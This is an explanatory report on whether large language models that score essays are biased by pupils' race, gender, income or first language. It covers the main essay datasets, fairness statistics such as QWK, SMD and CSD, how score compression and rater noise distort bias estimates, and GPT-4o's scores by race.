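# Demographic and First-Language Bias in Large Language Models That Score Essays

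## How language models score essays, and what bias in a score means

Automated essay scoring means scoring essays by computer. It began in 1966 with Project Essay Grade, which predicted scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later systems mostly added more features. Large language models, by contrast, are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. They can follow ordinary written instructions, including an instruction to score an essay. Researchers have tested them heavily as essay scorers since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, gathered 65 studies that compared a model's scores with those of human raters.

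Essay scores affect grades, course placement and university admission. If a score depends partly on the writer's race, gender, family income or first language (L1), two pupils who write equally well can get different opportunities. It is hard to establish whether language models cause this, partly because people use "bias" to mean several different things.

### From an essay to a number

A scoring prompt usually contains a rubric that describes the scores, the essay with its topic, and instructions on how to reply. A teacher might type something like this invented example:

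> You are an experienced teacher of grade 8 writing. Score the essay below from 1 (little or no mastery) to 6 (clear and consistent mastery). Consider the position, the evidence, the organisation, and the control of grammar and spelling. Give the score and one sentence of explanation.
>
> Topic: Should schools ban phones during lessons?
>
> Essay: I think phones should stay in the locker. Last year my class lose ten minutes every day because people was texting …

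The reply might read: "Score: 3. The essay takes a clear position and offers a relevant example, but it develops the point thinly and has several verb errors."

The model generates that reply a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the text before it. No separate routine counts errors or adds up marks. An explanation that comes after the score cannot have influenced it, so it is poor evidence of why the essay got a 3. The model can also give the same essay different scores on different runs. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) cites an early trial in which the agreement between GPT-3's repeated scores for the same essays had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of only 0.682. QWK measures agreement between two sets of scores and penalises large disagreements more; 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.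 Users can remove most of this variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero.

The invented prompt is an example of zero-shot prompting, because it contains no scored essays. Few-shot prompting adds a handful. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the rubric and three sample essays that human raters had scored 6, 3 and 1. They also assigned the model the role of an educator, broke the task into steps, and asked for a score and an explanation in a format that software can process. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave the same model a sample essay for every score from 1 to 6, along with the percentage of essays that received each score. In one experiment that Li and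 colleagues describe, adding sample essays to a prompt that had only described the score levels raised ChatGPT's agreement with human raters from 0.14 to 0.53.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal weights so that its outputs move closer to the scores humans gave a set of essays. Gayed's scorer is a version of Gemma 3, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, fine-tuned on 480 essays. Each training example paired the full rubric, the topic and the essay with the human score, such as 3.5. In use, the model takes a rubric, topic and essay and returns only a number. Gayed reports that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached a QWK of 0.78 in earlier work, well ahead of the more capable GPT-4 without fine-tuning. But Yang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning takes programming skill and computing power that many educators lack, whereas anyone can write a prompt.

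The choice of method also affects where a bias could come from. A fine-tuned scorer learns the habits of the raters who supplied its training scores, including any harshness towards a group. A prompted scorer relies more on associations learned from general text, although sample essays in a few-shot prompt can also affect its scores. Some fairness studies use older models such as BERT, which need fine-tuning to score essays, so their results may not apply to a chatbot prompted with a rubric.

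Most of the agreement figures that Li and colleagues collected lie between 0.30 and 0.80, which is usually considered fair to good. Of the 65 studies, 32 used GPT-4 and 22 used GPT-3.5, both of which have since been replaced by newer models.

### Who uses such scoring

The clearest evidence of use comes from classrooms. In Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), 16% of US teachers said they used AI tools for grading, while 37% said they used them at least once a month to prepare lessons. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reported that 59% of school educators had used AI tools for any task in the past year.

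Many teachers work without instructions from their schools. Ash and Senseman reported in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 18% of the 2,069 public school teachers Gallup surveyed in February and March 2026 had received any formal guidance from administrators. Nearly 60% had no guidance on grading and feedback, according to K-12 Dive. Teachers without guidance largely decide for themselves which model to use, how to prompt it and how to check its output.

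Companies also sell ready-made graders, including CoGrader, which says more than 100,000 teachers trust its product. In November 2026 it announced that its grader for Texas test questions came within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers and matched it exactly on 80.4%. These figures come from the company's own press release, which appeared as EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026). The company places the state's scoring guides in the prompt as calibration material and leaves the final decision to the teacher. The announcement doesn't break down the results by pupils' race, income or language, and overall agreement can be high even when a grader makes a systematic error for a small group.

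An automated engine does most of the initial grading of written answers on the Texas state reading tests, Menchaca (2026) reported in the Texas Tribune article *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. Schools filed 64,489 requests for rescoring in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier, according to the Tribune's figures, which Bot Mutiny summarises in *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). Human rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores, but people had given 42% of those original scores, so only some of the corrections were to the engine's grading. State officials say the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not learn from one answer to the next. This distinction is weak because a language model that scores each essay in a fresh session does not learn between essays either. Still,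 by the state's account the engine is not a generative model, so the Texas dispute is not direct evidence about generative models.

### Three things that people call bias

Suppose someone claims that a model is biased against boys. The claim could rest on any of these observations, with invented numbers:

- A gap in average scores: the model gives boys' essays 3.0 on average and girls' essays 3.3.
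- An error gap: the model scores boys' essays 0.2 points below the human raters on average, and girls' essays level with them.
- An effect of an identity cue: the same essay gets a 4 with "Emma" at the top and a 3 with "Jack".

A gap in average scores between groups does not by itself show that the scorer is biased, because the essays may differ in quality. Pupils do not get equal teaching, and people who take a language test have not had equal exposure to the language. Burleigh and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave Black pupils lower scores on average than Asian pupils, as the human raters had. They concluded that only further analysis could separate rating bias from real differences in performance.

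Equal average scores also don't show that a model is unbiased. Suppose human raters average 3.5 for one group and 3.0 for another. A model that agreed with them on every essay would reproduce the half-point gap but have no error gap. A model that averaged 3.25 for both groups would score the first group a quarter of a point lower than the human raters did and the second a quarter of a point higher. Score compression, the tendency to give too many middle scores and too few extreme ones, can produce this pattern even if the model is not sensitive to who the writers are.

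The error gap deals with the problem by comparing each essay's machine score with its human reference score, the score trained human raters gave it. Subtracting the human score from the machine score gives the essay's error, and the error gap is the difference between the two groups' average errors. In the example about boys and girls it is 0.2 points. This measure is far more informative than a gap in average scores, but any flaws in the human scores carry over to it. If the human raters marked a group's essays too harshly, a model that copied their scores exactly would show an error gap of zero, and a fairer model would appear to favour that group.

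Researchers can test for bias without human scores by changing an identity cue, which is anything in the prompt or essay that hints at the writer's group, such as a label, a name or a turn of phrase. If only the name changes and the score changes by more than it does between repeated runs, the name caused the difference. The experiment cannot establish how often such cues reach the model in practice. A teacher who pastes in an essay without a name removes that cue, but any cues in the prose remain.

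### Why first language is the hardest case

No rubric awards points for a pupil's name, race or family income, and a name is easy to delete. First language is different because it shapes the writing itself. Gayed lists effects on how arguments are organised, sentence complexity, types of error and word choice. Some of these effects belong in the score. In ASAP 2.0, one of the main essay collections in this field, human raters score language control and mechanics as well as argument and evidence, according to *RubricWorld* (2026). In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by pupils still learning English, raters score six traits, five of which concern language more than ideas. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) lists the six as cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions.

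A Japanese speaker may leave out "the" because Japanese has no articles. A scorer that deducts points for this under "grammar" is applying the rubric. The same writer may also save the main claim for the last paragraph, or use a phrase that is clear but that few native speakers would choose. If no criterion in the rubric covers these habits, they are construct-irrelevant features, meaning properties of the writing that the scorer should not judge, and deducting points for them is unfair. A single sentence can contain both errors that the rubric covers and features that it doesn't. Even for the errors that count, the scorer still has to determine how much to deduct.

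The difficulty of separating language from ideas weakens every test for first-language bias. A lower average score for one language group may be entirely deserved. A gap in scoring error between groups depends on the human raters used for comparison, who also had to separate language from ideas and may have done it badly. An experimenter can swap "Emma" for "Jack" without changing the rest of the essay, but removing the traces of a first language means rewriting the essay, possibly into a better one.

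American school datasets usually record whether a pupil is an English language learner (ELL), a school designation for someone still acquiring English. This is different from having another first language. A pupil who grew up speaking Spanish and now writes fluent English may not be an ELL, and a two-way split of the data would then put this pupil among the "native" writers. Yang and colleagues nonetheless describe their groups as native and non-native speakers, and *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) divides ASAP 2.0 into about 21,000 "native" and 3,300 "ESL" writers. Because ELLs are defined by their limited English, their average scores should be lower even with a perfect scorer. ELL status reflects a stage of learning English, so results for ELL pupils cannot show whether a model treats a Korean speaker differently from a German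 speaker of equal skill.

### The essays behind most of the studies

A researcher looking for an error gap needs essays with human scores and information about the writers. Few public collections have both, and researchers use three of them repeatedly.

| Collection | Essays | Writers | Human scores | Recorded about the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE 2.0 | Over 25,000 | US pupils in grades 6–12 | 1 to 6 | Gender, race or ethnicity, grade, ELL status, disability; economic disadvantage for a portion |
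| ASAP 2.0 | About 24,000 | US middle and high school pupils | 1 to 6 | Gender, race or ethnicity, ELL status, disability, economic disadvantage |
| TOEFL11 | 12,100 | People taking the TOEFL English test in 2006–2007 | Low, medium or high | First language, 11 groups |

The Learning Agency Lab, Georgia State University and Vanderbilt University created PERSUADE 2.0 together. Smith (2025) reports in *Improving Student Writing Through AI* that they selected its argumentative essays from about 600,000 provided by eight organisations and states. The corpus counts students as economically disadvantaged if they are eligible for federal help such as free or reduced-price school lunches. The essays answer 15 prompts, which the corpus paper, *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*, divides into independent writing and writing from source texts. Because the collection omits the source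 texts and lacks demographic data for some topics, Yang and colleagues kept only six independent writing topics. Their test portion included 561 essays by writers they class as non-native, and 374 of these answered a single prompt, on distance learning, so an effect of that topic could be mistaken for an effect of language.

ASAP 2.0 replaces ASAP, an older benchmark that provided essays and scores but no information about the writers (*Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, 2026). The new version adds demographic data, consistent rubrics and the source texts (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality*, 2025). Its essays all argue from a source and average 363 words. *RubricWorld* traces them to PERSUADE 2.0, but only some can come from there, because thousands of PERSUADE's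 25,000 essays are independent writing. Any overlap means that matching results from the two collections are not fully independent evidence. Both collections are also public, so a model may have been trained on the essays and their scores. To guard against this, Burleigh and colleagues used about 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays that the makers had held back.

High scores are rare in ASAP 2.0. Of the 14,711 essays in *RubricWorld*'s training portion, 127 (less than 1%) have a 6, while 86% have a 2, 3 or 4. A program that gave every essay a 3 would therefore come within one point of the human raters 86% of the time, which makes 86% the baseline for judging claims of within-one-point accuracy.

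TOEFL11 is the only one of the three that records first language itself. It contains 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Telugu and Turkish), written on eight prompts. It has no essays by native English speakers, so it can be used to compare learners with different first languages but not to compare learners with native writers. The groups differ greatly in level. By Gayed's count, the official raters placed 61.2% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17.1% of the Japanese speakers', a gap that a flawless scorer would reproduce.

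The published human scores are coarse, however. At least two trained raters scored each essay on a five-point scale, but the public data give only a band: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). A model could add half a point to every German speaker's 2.5 and leave every Japanese speaker's 2.5 unchanged, and all of those essays would still count as correctly scored.

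## How unfair scoring is measured

Researchers who compare a model's scores with human scores can choose from about half a dozen statistics, and the same model can appear fair by some and unfair by others. Many of these statistics come from ETS, the US testing company that makes the TOEFL, and most are older than ChatGPT. A small invented data set shows how much their results can differ.

Ten writers in group A and ten in group B each write an essay, and human raters score the essays from 1 to 6. Group A gets five 3s and five 5s, an average of 4. Group B gets five 1s and five 3s, an average of 2. Three machines then score the same 20 essays:

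- The compressing scorer turns every human 1 into a 2, leaves every 3 alone and turns every 5 into a 4. It takes no notice of who wrote the essay.
- The biased scorer agrees with the humans on the 1s and 5s. It raises group A's 3s to 4 and lowers group B's 3s to 2.
- The erratic scorer agrees with the humans on everything except group B's 3s. It raises two of these by a point, lowers two by a point and gets one right.

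### Agreement across all the essays

The usual headline figure is QWK. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for ETS's software for checking scoring engines, gives this formula, with M for the machine score and H for the human score:

QWK = 2 × Cov(M, H) ÷ [Var(M) + Var(H) + (mean of M − mean of H)²]

The covariance in the numerator is large when the machine's scores rise and fall with the human ones. The denominator grows when either set of scores is more spread out or when the two averages are further apart. For the compressing scorer, the covariance is 1, the variances are 0.5 and 2, and the averages are equal, so QWK is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.80. QWK is 0.89 for the biased scorer and 0.95 for the erratic one.

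The formula has no term for group membership. In this example, a machine that favours group A ranks above one that compresses scores but treats everyone alike, because compression lowers agreement more than favouritism does. Agreement within one point is even less useful, because all three machines score 100% on it.

This can also happen in large samples. Suppose a machine gives every pupil the same score as the human rater, except that it always gives English language learners one point less. Suppose also that these learners write 14% of the essays, roughly their share of ASAP 2.0. If the human scores have a variance of 1 and the learners' average human score matches everyone else's, QWK is still about 0.93. Exact agreement is 86%, and agreement within one point is 100%.

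That machine would also meet the standard cut-offs for the whole sample, which *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces to a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. QWK or the correlation should be at least 0.70 and less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters, and the machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. The machine that penalises every English learner has a QWK of 0.93, which is at most 0.07 below human agreement, and its average is only 0.14 standard deviations below the human average. Yet many studies of essay scoring report only QWK, a practice that *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) criticises.

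### Comparing the groups

An obvious improvement is to compare the averages group by group. The standardised mean difference (SMD) for a group is:

SMD = (group's mean of M − group's mean of H) ÷ standard deviation of H in the whole sample

A group is usually flagged if its SMD exceeds 0.10 or 0.15 in either direction, according to ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021). If the standard deviation is one point, an SMD of −0.15 could mean that the model gives 15 of every 100 pupils in the group one point less than the human raters did. With the same standard deviation, the SMD for the English learners above would be −1, far past either threshold.

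ETS treats an SMD above a threshold as a reason to look closer. In one of its case studies, an engine scored five test questions, and analysts compared the results by race or ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status. Two SMDs exceeded 0.10. ETS accepted the one of 0.12 because the group was small and a review found no real fairness problem in the question. The other was 0.145, just under the looser threshold, but ETS dropped that question from the reported scores because its wording was potentially troublesome, the group was large, and the effect on many group members' results was substantial.

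RSMTool now uses a variant, the difference between standardised means (DSM), because the older calculation was very sensitive to how the scores were distributed. The tool converts each machine score to its distance from the machine's overall average, measured in standard deviations of the machine scores, and does the same for the human scores. DSM is the group's average difference between the two. Standardising both sets puts them on the same scale, even if the machine's scores are bunched more closely together than the human ones.

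Positive and negative errors can cancel out when averaged within a group, so some researchers compare the size of the errors instead. In their study of GPT-4o, Yang and colleagues used the difference in mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors in one group minus the average size in the other. This measure can miss bias, because it would be zero for a model that gave every writer in group A one point too many and every writer in group B one point too few.

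Three further statistics come from Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*. Each is an R², the share of the variation in some quantity that a regression explains, and zero is the ideal value. Loukina, Biggs and Madnani, in *Source code for rsmtool.fairness_utils*, set out the exact regressions:

- Overall score accuracy (OSA) is the share of variation in the squared error, (M − H)², that group membership explains. It detects a machine that is less accurate for one group, whatever the direction of its errors.
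- Overall score difference (OSD) is the share of variation in the signed error, M − H, that group membership explains. It detects overscoring and underscoring. RSMTool's documentation labels this quantity "absolute error", but the code keeps the sign.
- Conditional score difference (CSD) starts with a regression of the signed error on the human score, then adds group membership. The rise in R² is the CSD. It detects groups that get different errors on essays with the same human score.

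A simpler option is accuracy within proficiency bands, which takes the essays that human raters placed at a given level and compares how often the machine agrees with the raters in each group. This suits TOEFL11, where the public human scores are only low, medium or high. The table applies all these statistics to the 20 essays. Its R² values omit RSMTool's small correction for the number of terms in the regression.

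| Statistic | Compressing scorer | Biased scorer | Erratic scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Error gap, A minus B | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| SMD for A and for B | −0.34, +0.34 | +0.34, −0.34 | 0, 0 |
| DSM for A and for B | 0, 0 | +0.24, −0.24 | −0.03, +0.03 |
| Difference in mean absolute error, A minus B | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| OSA | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
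| OSD | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| CSD | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Exact agreement on human 3s, A and B | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 20% |

OSD is the same for the compressing and the biased scorer, although only the biased scorer uses the writer's group. CSD distinguishes them completely. Accuracy on essays with a human score of 3 doesn't reveal the bias, because the biased scorer gets all of them wrong, scoring one group too high and the other too low. The erratic scorer has the same average signed error in both groups, but it will probably give the wrong score to a group B writer whose human score is 3. OSA and the difference in mean absolute error detect this.

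Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, ask for both similar accuracy across groups and an average signed error near zero in each group. A biased or erratic scorer would fail this standard, but so would one that compresses the range of scores, even though it treats everyone alike.

Machine learning researchers often use another test, equalised odds. Plasencia-Calaña (2025), in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, applied it to several scoring methods, including prompts for GPT-4o-mini. For each possible score, the test compares how often the machine gives that score correctly and how often wrongly in each group. If the test groups all the other scores together, it cannot distinguish the compressing scorer from the biased one. Both wrongly give a 4 to half of group A's essays and to none of group B's. In one case those essays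 deserved a 5 and in the other a 3, but the test counts both as "not a 4".

The R² statistics also understate bias against small groups, which matters for English learners in particular, because a small group cannot explain much variation even when its scores are badly biased. Suppose a machine scores every member of one group half a point too low, and its other errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. OSD is about 0.11 if the group makes up half the sample, but about 0.02 if it makes up 4%. Yang and colleagues addressed this by giving essays from the minority more weight in the regressions, but weighting does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few essays. One of their six topics had only 26 essays by writers they class as non-native. With the same spread of errors, the 95% margin on that group's average error is almost 0.3 points either way, about twice the looser ETS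 threshold for a scale with a standard deviation of one point. For the topic with 374 such essays, the margin is about 0.07.

### How compression imitates bias

The compressing scorer's error gap is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a machine gives every essay the score

M = a + b × H

where a and b are the same for all writers and b is below 1, so that scores bunch towards the middle. Group A's average machine score is then a + b × (A's human mean). Subtracting A's human mean leaves its average error, a + (b − 1) × (A's human mean). Group B's average error has the same form. When one is subtracted from the other, a disappears:

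error gap = (b − 1) × (A's human mean − B's human mean)

In the example, b is 0.5 and the human means are 4 and 2, so the gap is (0.5 − 1) × (4 − 2), or −1 point. Whenever b is below 1, the group with the higher human scores looks underscored and the other group looks favoured.

Compression can also hide a real penalty. Suppose b is 0.6 and the human means are 3.5 for group A and 3.0 for group B. Compression alone produces an error gap of −0.2. If the machine also takes 0.2 points from every essay in group B, the two effects cancel and the error gap is zero. A researcher who looked only at OSD would conclude that the machine was fair.

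Real engines do compress the range of scores. In another ETS case study, the human scores had a standard deviation of 0.96, while an upgraded engine's scores had a standard deviation of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores. The slope b is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the engine's standard deviation to the human one, or about 0.61 here. An engine with that slope that scored everyone the same way would show an error gap of about −0.20 between groups whose mean human scores differ by half a point.

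Some of this is a by-product of training. When a model can't predict an essay's score reliably, predicting a score near the middle gives the smallest squared error on average. Stretching the model's scores afterwards would remove the gap but also magnify its random errors.

Comparing essays with equal human scores removes the artefact. Among essays that the raters gave a 4, the machine gives both groups a + 4b, whatever the groups' averages. In the example with the hidden penalty, this comparison would recover the full 0.2 points. CSD makes the same comparison with a regression, but it relies on scores that both groups receive. Among the 20 essays, all the evidence comes from the 3s, because nobody in group A got a 1 and nobody in group B got a 5. RSMTool's regression also estimates a single group effect for all score levels, so a machine that marked down a group's best essays and marked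 up its weakest could have a CSD near zero.

DSM fully removes compression only when the machine's scores are perfectly correlated with the human ones. If the correlation is r, an impartial machine still shows a difference in DSM between the groups of (r − 1) × the gap in human means, measured in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and groups half a standard deviation apart, the difference is −0.1.

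Compression is still harmful, because a writer who deserves a 5 and gets a 4 loses a point, and a group with more strong writers loses more points in total. Correcting the totals by group only replaces this unfairness with another. The developer could bring the compressing scorer's error gap to zero by adding half a point to every essay in group A and subtracting half a point from every essay in group B, but then two essays that both got a 3 from human raters would get 3.5 in group A and 2.5 in group B. Loukina and her co-authors found such conflicts in simulated and real scores from an English proficiency test, where they looked at test-takers' native languages. They concluded that a scorer may be unable to satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and that the right remedy depends on which definition its developers choose.

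### Noise in the human scores

Matching essays on their human scores is an imperfect way to measure unfair scoring because trained raters disagree. Some essays get a 4 from a generous rater and others get a 4 from a strict one. Test theory therefore distinguishes an essay's observed score from its true score, T, the average score that all possible trained raters would give it.

Suppose a machine gives every essay its true score exactly. It is as fair as a machine can be by this standard. Now take only the essays with a human 4. In the group with lower scores, more of these will be true 3.5s that met a generous rater, simply because the group has more 3.5s than 4.5s. A standard formula, which assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, gives the expected true score:

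expected T = R × H + (1 − R) × group's mean

R is the reliability, the share of the variation in human scores within a group that reflects real differences between essays. With a reliability of 0.8 and group means of 3.5 and 3.0, essays with a human score of 4 have an expected true score of 3.9 in group A and 3.8 in group B. The perfect machine will therefore appear to mark group B down by 0.1 points at every score level. Collecting more essays doesn't help, because the problem is the error in each human score. Wide proficiency bands make it worse, because two groups in the same band can differ in average level even without rater error.

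Rater noise therefore distorts the comparison at equal human scores in the opposite direction to compression's effect on the raw error gap. If a machine compresses scores but is otherwise impartial, the lower-scoring group looks favoured in the raw gap and penalised at equal human scores. If a lower-scoring group is underscored even in the raw gap, that is fairly strong evidence of a penalty, because compression shifts the gap the other way. Underscoring that appears only at equal human scores is weaker evidence, since rater noise alone could produce it.

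Researchers can measure the noise in human scores if two people have independently scored at least some of the essays. The variance of the rater error is the sum of the squared differences between the two raters' scores, divided by twice the number of essays scored twice. If two raters differ by one point on 40% of these essays and agree on the rest, the error variance is 0.2. In a group whose human scores have a variance of 1, the reliability is then 0.8. Researchers can't do this calculation if only one final score per essay is published.

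Correcting for rater noise can change a result considerably. The noise flattens the apparent relation between machine and human scores, so the slope of 0.61 for ETS's engine overstates its compression. Two human raters on that test agreed with a QWK of 0.79. If we take this as the reliability, the slope against true scores is 0.61 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.77. For groups half a point apart, the error gap expected from compression then shrinks from −0.20 to about −0.11.

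For the same reason, ETS suggests it may be better to compare essays with equal true scores than with equal human ratings, and points to statistical methods that Johnson and McCaffrey published in 2021. ETS expects a threshold of 0.10, or possibly 0.15, to be useful with these methods too, but says they are too new to have settled rules. A more direct solution is to add raters. For a French language exam, Wilkens and colleagues used a main collection of about 27,000 essays with two raters each and another 961 essays with at least nine. Averaging nine independent raters would cut an error variance of 0.2 to about 0.02.

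ETS also uses true scores to judge overall accuracy, with a statistic called the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between M and T) ÷ Var(T)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the machine does no better than giving every essay the average score. PRMSE can differ sharply from QWK. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with a QWK of 0.86 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. ETS takes 0.70 as a rough minimum and says that above 0.95 there is little opportunity for bias across subgroups. This understates the risk for small groups. If a machine scored 95% of writers perfectly and the other 5% a full standard deviation too low, its PRMSE would still be 0.95.

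### When the raters themselves are biased

Averaging raters' scores removes only the errors that vary from one rater to the next. If most raters mistake unfamiliar phrasing for weak reasoning, their average will be too low, and so will the "true score", which is by definition an average of human ratings. High agreement between human raters doesn't rule out this bias, because two raters with the same prejudice will agree with each other.

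A machine that copies prejudiced raters gets a perfect result on every statistic in the table. A fairer machine would show a gap in favour of the group that the raters mark down, and its developers might "correct" this gap by making the machine as unfair as the raters.

ETS says human scores should be used as a yardstick only when there is evidence that raters follow the rubric and are not biased as a group, and when essays are assigned to raters effectively at random. Random assignment matters because a strict rater who happened to mark most of one group's essays would create a score gap between groups without any prejudice.

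Checking the raters for bias requires evidence other than their essay scores. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) examined both human and BERT scores on a test of spoken English for gender and first-language bias. They looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal overall ability but from different groups tend to get different scores on a particular task. This method works well for a bias that affects only some tasks. But if raters mark a group down on every task, the estimate of the group's overall ability also falls, and the bias can go undetected.

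Multiple-choice questions offer another check because no rater scores them. If two groups do equally well on a multiple-choice section but raters give one of them lower essay scores, the raters may be scoring that group unfairly. The comparison is only suggestive, since choosing a correct sentence and writing an argument are different skills, and a group can be better at one than the other because of how its schools teach English.

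### Testing without human scores

Experiments that change an identity cue avoid the human yardstick altogether. The researcher has the machine score each essay twice, say with a boy's name and with a girl's, and averages the difference:

cue effect = average of (score with cue 1 − score with cue 2)

Each essay is scored under both cues, so it serves as its own comparison. This removes differences in quality between the groups, along with the artefact that compression creates from them. The design uses no human raters, so rater noise and rater bias cannot affect the result. It is also more precise than comparing separate groups. Suppose essay scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the differences between each essay's two scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing the average scores of two separate groups of 200 essays gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 points, whereas scoring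 one set of 200 essays under both cues gives a margin of about 0.07.

The experiment does not measure accuracy. A machine that gave every essay a 3 would have a cue effect of zero, even if most of those scores were wrong. If the same essay gets a 4 under the name "Emma" and a 3 under "Jack", only a judgement of the essay can establish whether the 4 is too high or the 3 is too low. Scoring a third version without a name shows which name changed the score, though the score without a name may also be wrong. Compression can still shrink the measured effect, because a machine that rarely gives any score but 3 will rarely change its score in response to a name. A zero effect for names does not rule out bias in response to the writer's choice of words.

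Testing how an essay's wording affects its score is harder. Debelak and Ziegler propose a related check in which the researcher adds random typos to an essay and scores it again. Ten typos should hardly change the score, while fifty should lower it. They treat a few typos as irrelevant because their example concerns overall writing quality, but if the rubric includes spelling, a deduction for ten typos might be correct. Rewriting an essay to remove first-language features raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to judge whether the new version is equally good.

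## Machine and human scores compared by race, income and gender

The simplest test for bias is to have a model score essays that people have already scored and see whether its errors differ between groups. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, ETS researchers Johnson and Zhang (2024) did this for race. They gave GPT-4o all 13,121 of PERSUADE 2.0's independent-writing essays, in which pupils argue a position without source texts. The prompt contained the human raters' scoring guide but no scored examples or information about the writers. The detailed results come from a June 2024 draft that the researchers shared with The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, so the published figures may differ slightly.

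### An extra loss for Asian American students

GPT-4o scored the essays much lower than the human raters did, with an average of 2.8 compared with 3.7. Its scores for White, Black and Hispanic students were each about 0.9 points lower on average. For Asian American students they were about 1.1 points lower (3.2 compared with 4.3), though this group still had the highest average. The extra penalty for Asian American students is 0.2 points based on the rounded averages, while the news article gives it as a quarter of a point. If the human scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which is typical of PERSUADE, the extra penalty is roughly 0.2 standard deviations. ETS normally flags a group when the difference reaches 0.10 or 0.15 standard deviations. Johnson and Zhang considered the extra penalty modest but too large to ignore.

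OpenAI's models do not always score more harshly than human raters. In *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, gave 949 PERSUADE essays an average score of 3.36, almost exactly the human average of 3.38. It scored 493 history essays from schools in Southern California more generously than the human raters did, with an average of 3.44 against their 3.16.

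If a machine lowers every essay's score by the same amount, the error gap between groups is zero, but the pass rate can still fall more for some groups than for others. Suppose human raters give two groups average scores of 3.9 and 3.3, the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.1, and the pass mark is 2.5. About 10% of the first group and 23% of the second fail. If a machine scores every essay 0.9 points lower, the failure rates rise to about 32% and 54%. That is about 22 more failures per 100 pupils in the first group and 30 in the second, because a larger share of the second group's essays were just above the pass mark.

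### How much compression explains

Human raters gave the highest scores to essays by Asian American students, so a scorer that compresses the scale would lower their scores more than other students' even if race did not influence it. Their human average was 0.6 points above the overall average. With a slope of 0.6, a one-point difference in human scores becomes a 0.6-point difference in machine scores. Compression would therefore lower their scores by an extra 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 points, which is very close to the extra drop observed.

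Establishing that GPT-4o's slope was 0.6 is much harder. The averages give (3.2 − 2.8) ÷ (4.3 − 3.7), or 0.67, but because they are rounded, the true value could be anywhere between 0.43 and 1.0. The calculation is also circular, because it uses the Asian American average that compression is supposed to explain.

Some of the score counts show heavy compression at the top of the scale. Human raters gave a 6 to 732 essays, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three. It also gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that human raters had scored 5. The Hechinger Report suggests that the shortage of 6s may have affected many Asian American students. The shortage alone probably explains less than half of their extra loss. If the human scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 14% of Asian American essays would have a 6, compared with 5.6% of all essays. Taking one additional point from each of these essays would lower the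 Asian American average by about 0.08 points more than the overall average. The rest would have to come from essays with lower human scores, such as the many 5s that became 3s.

The results for the other groups do not fit a constant slope of 0.6. One reader of the article calculated from its table that GPT-4o's average score was 77% of the human average for white students and 73% for Black and Hispanic students. Each group lost about 0.9 points, so the human averages must have been roughly 3.9 and 3.3. With a slope of 0.6, white students would have lost about 0.24 points more than Black and Hispanic students, but they lost about the same. A reader's calculation from rounded figures is weak evidence, but human scores follow a similar pattern in the other half of PERSUADE, which consists of essays based on source texts. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*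 (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) used training essays from that half, with human averages of 3.10 for white students, 2.80 for Hispanic students and 2.58 for Black students.

Two explanations fit these numbers, and they have very different implications:

- GPT-4o may take about 0.9 points from weak and average essays alike and more only from the best ones. Asian American students would then lose more simply because they wrote more of the best essays.
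- GPT-4o may compress the whole scale. Black and Hispanic students should then have lost less than white students, and some other penalty must have cancelled their advantage.

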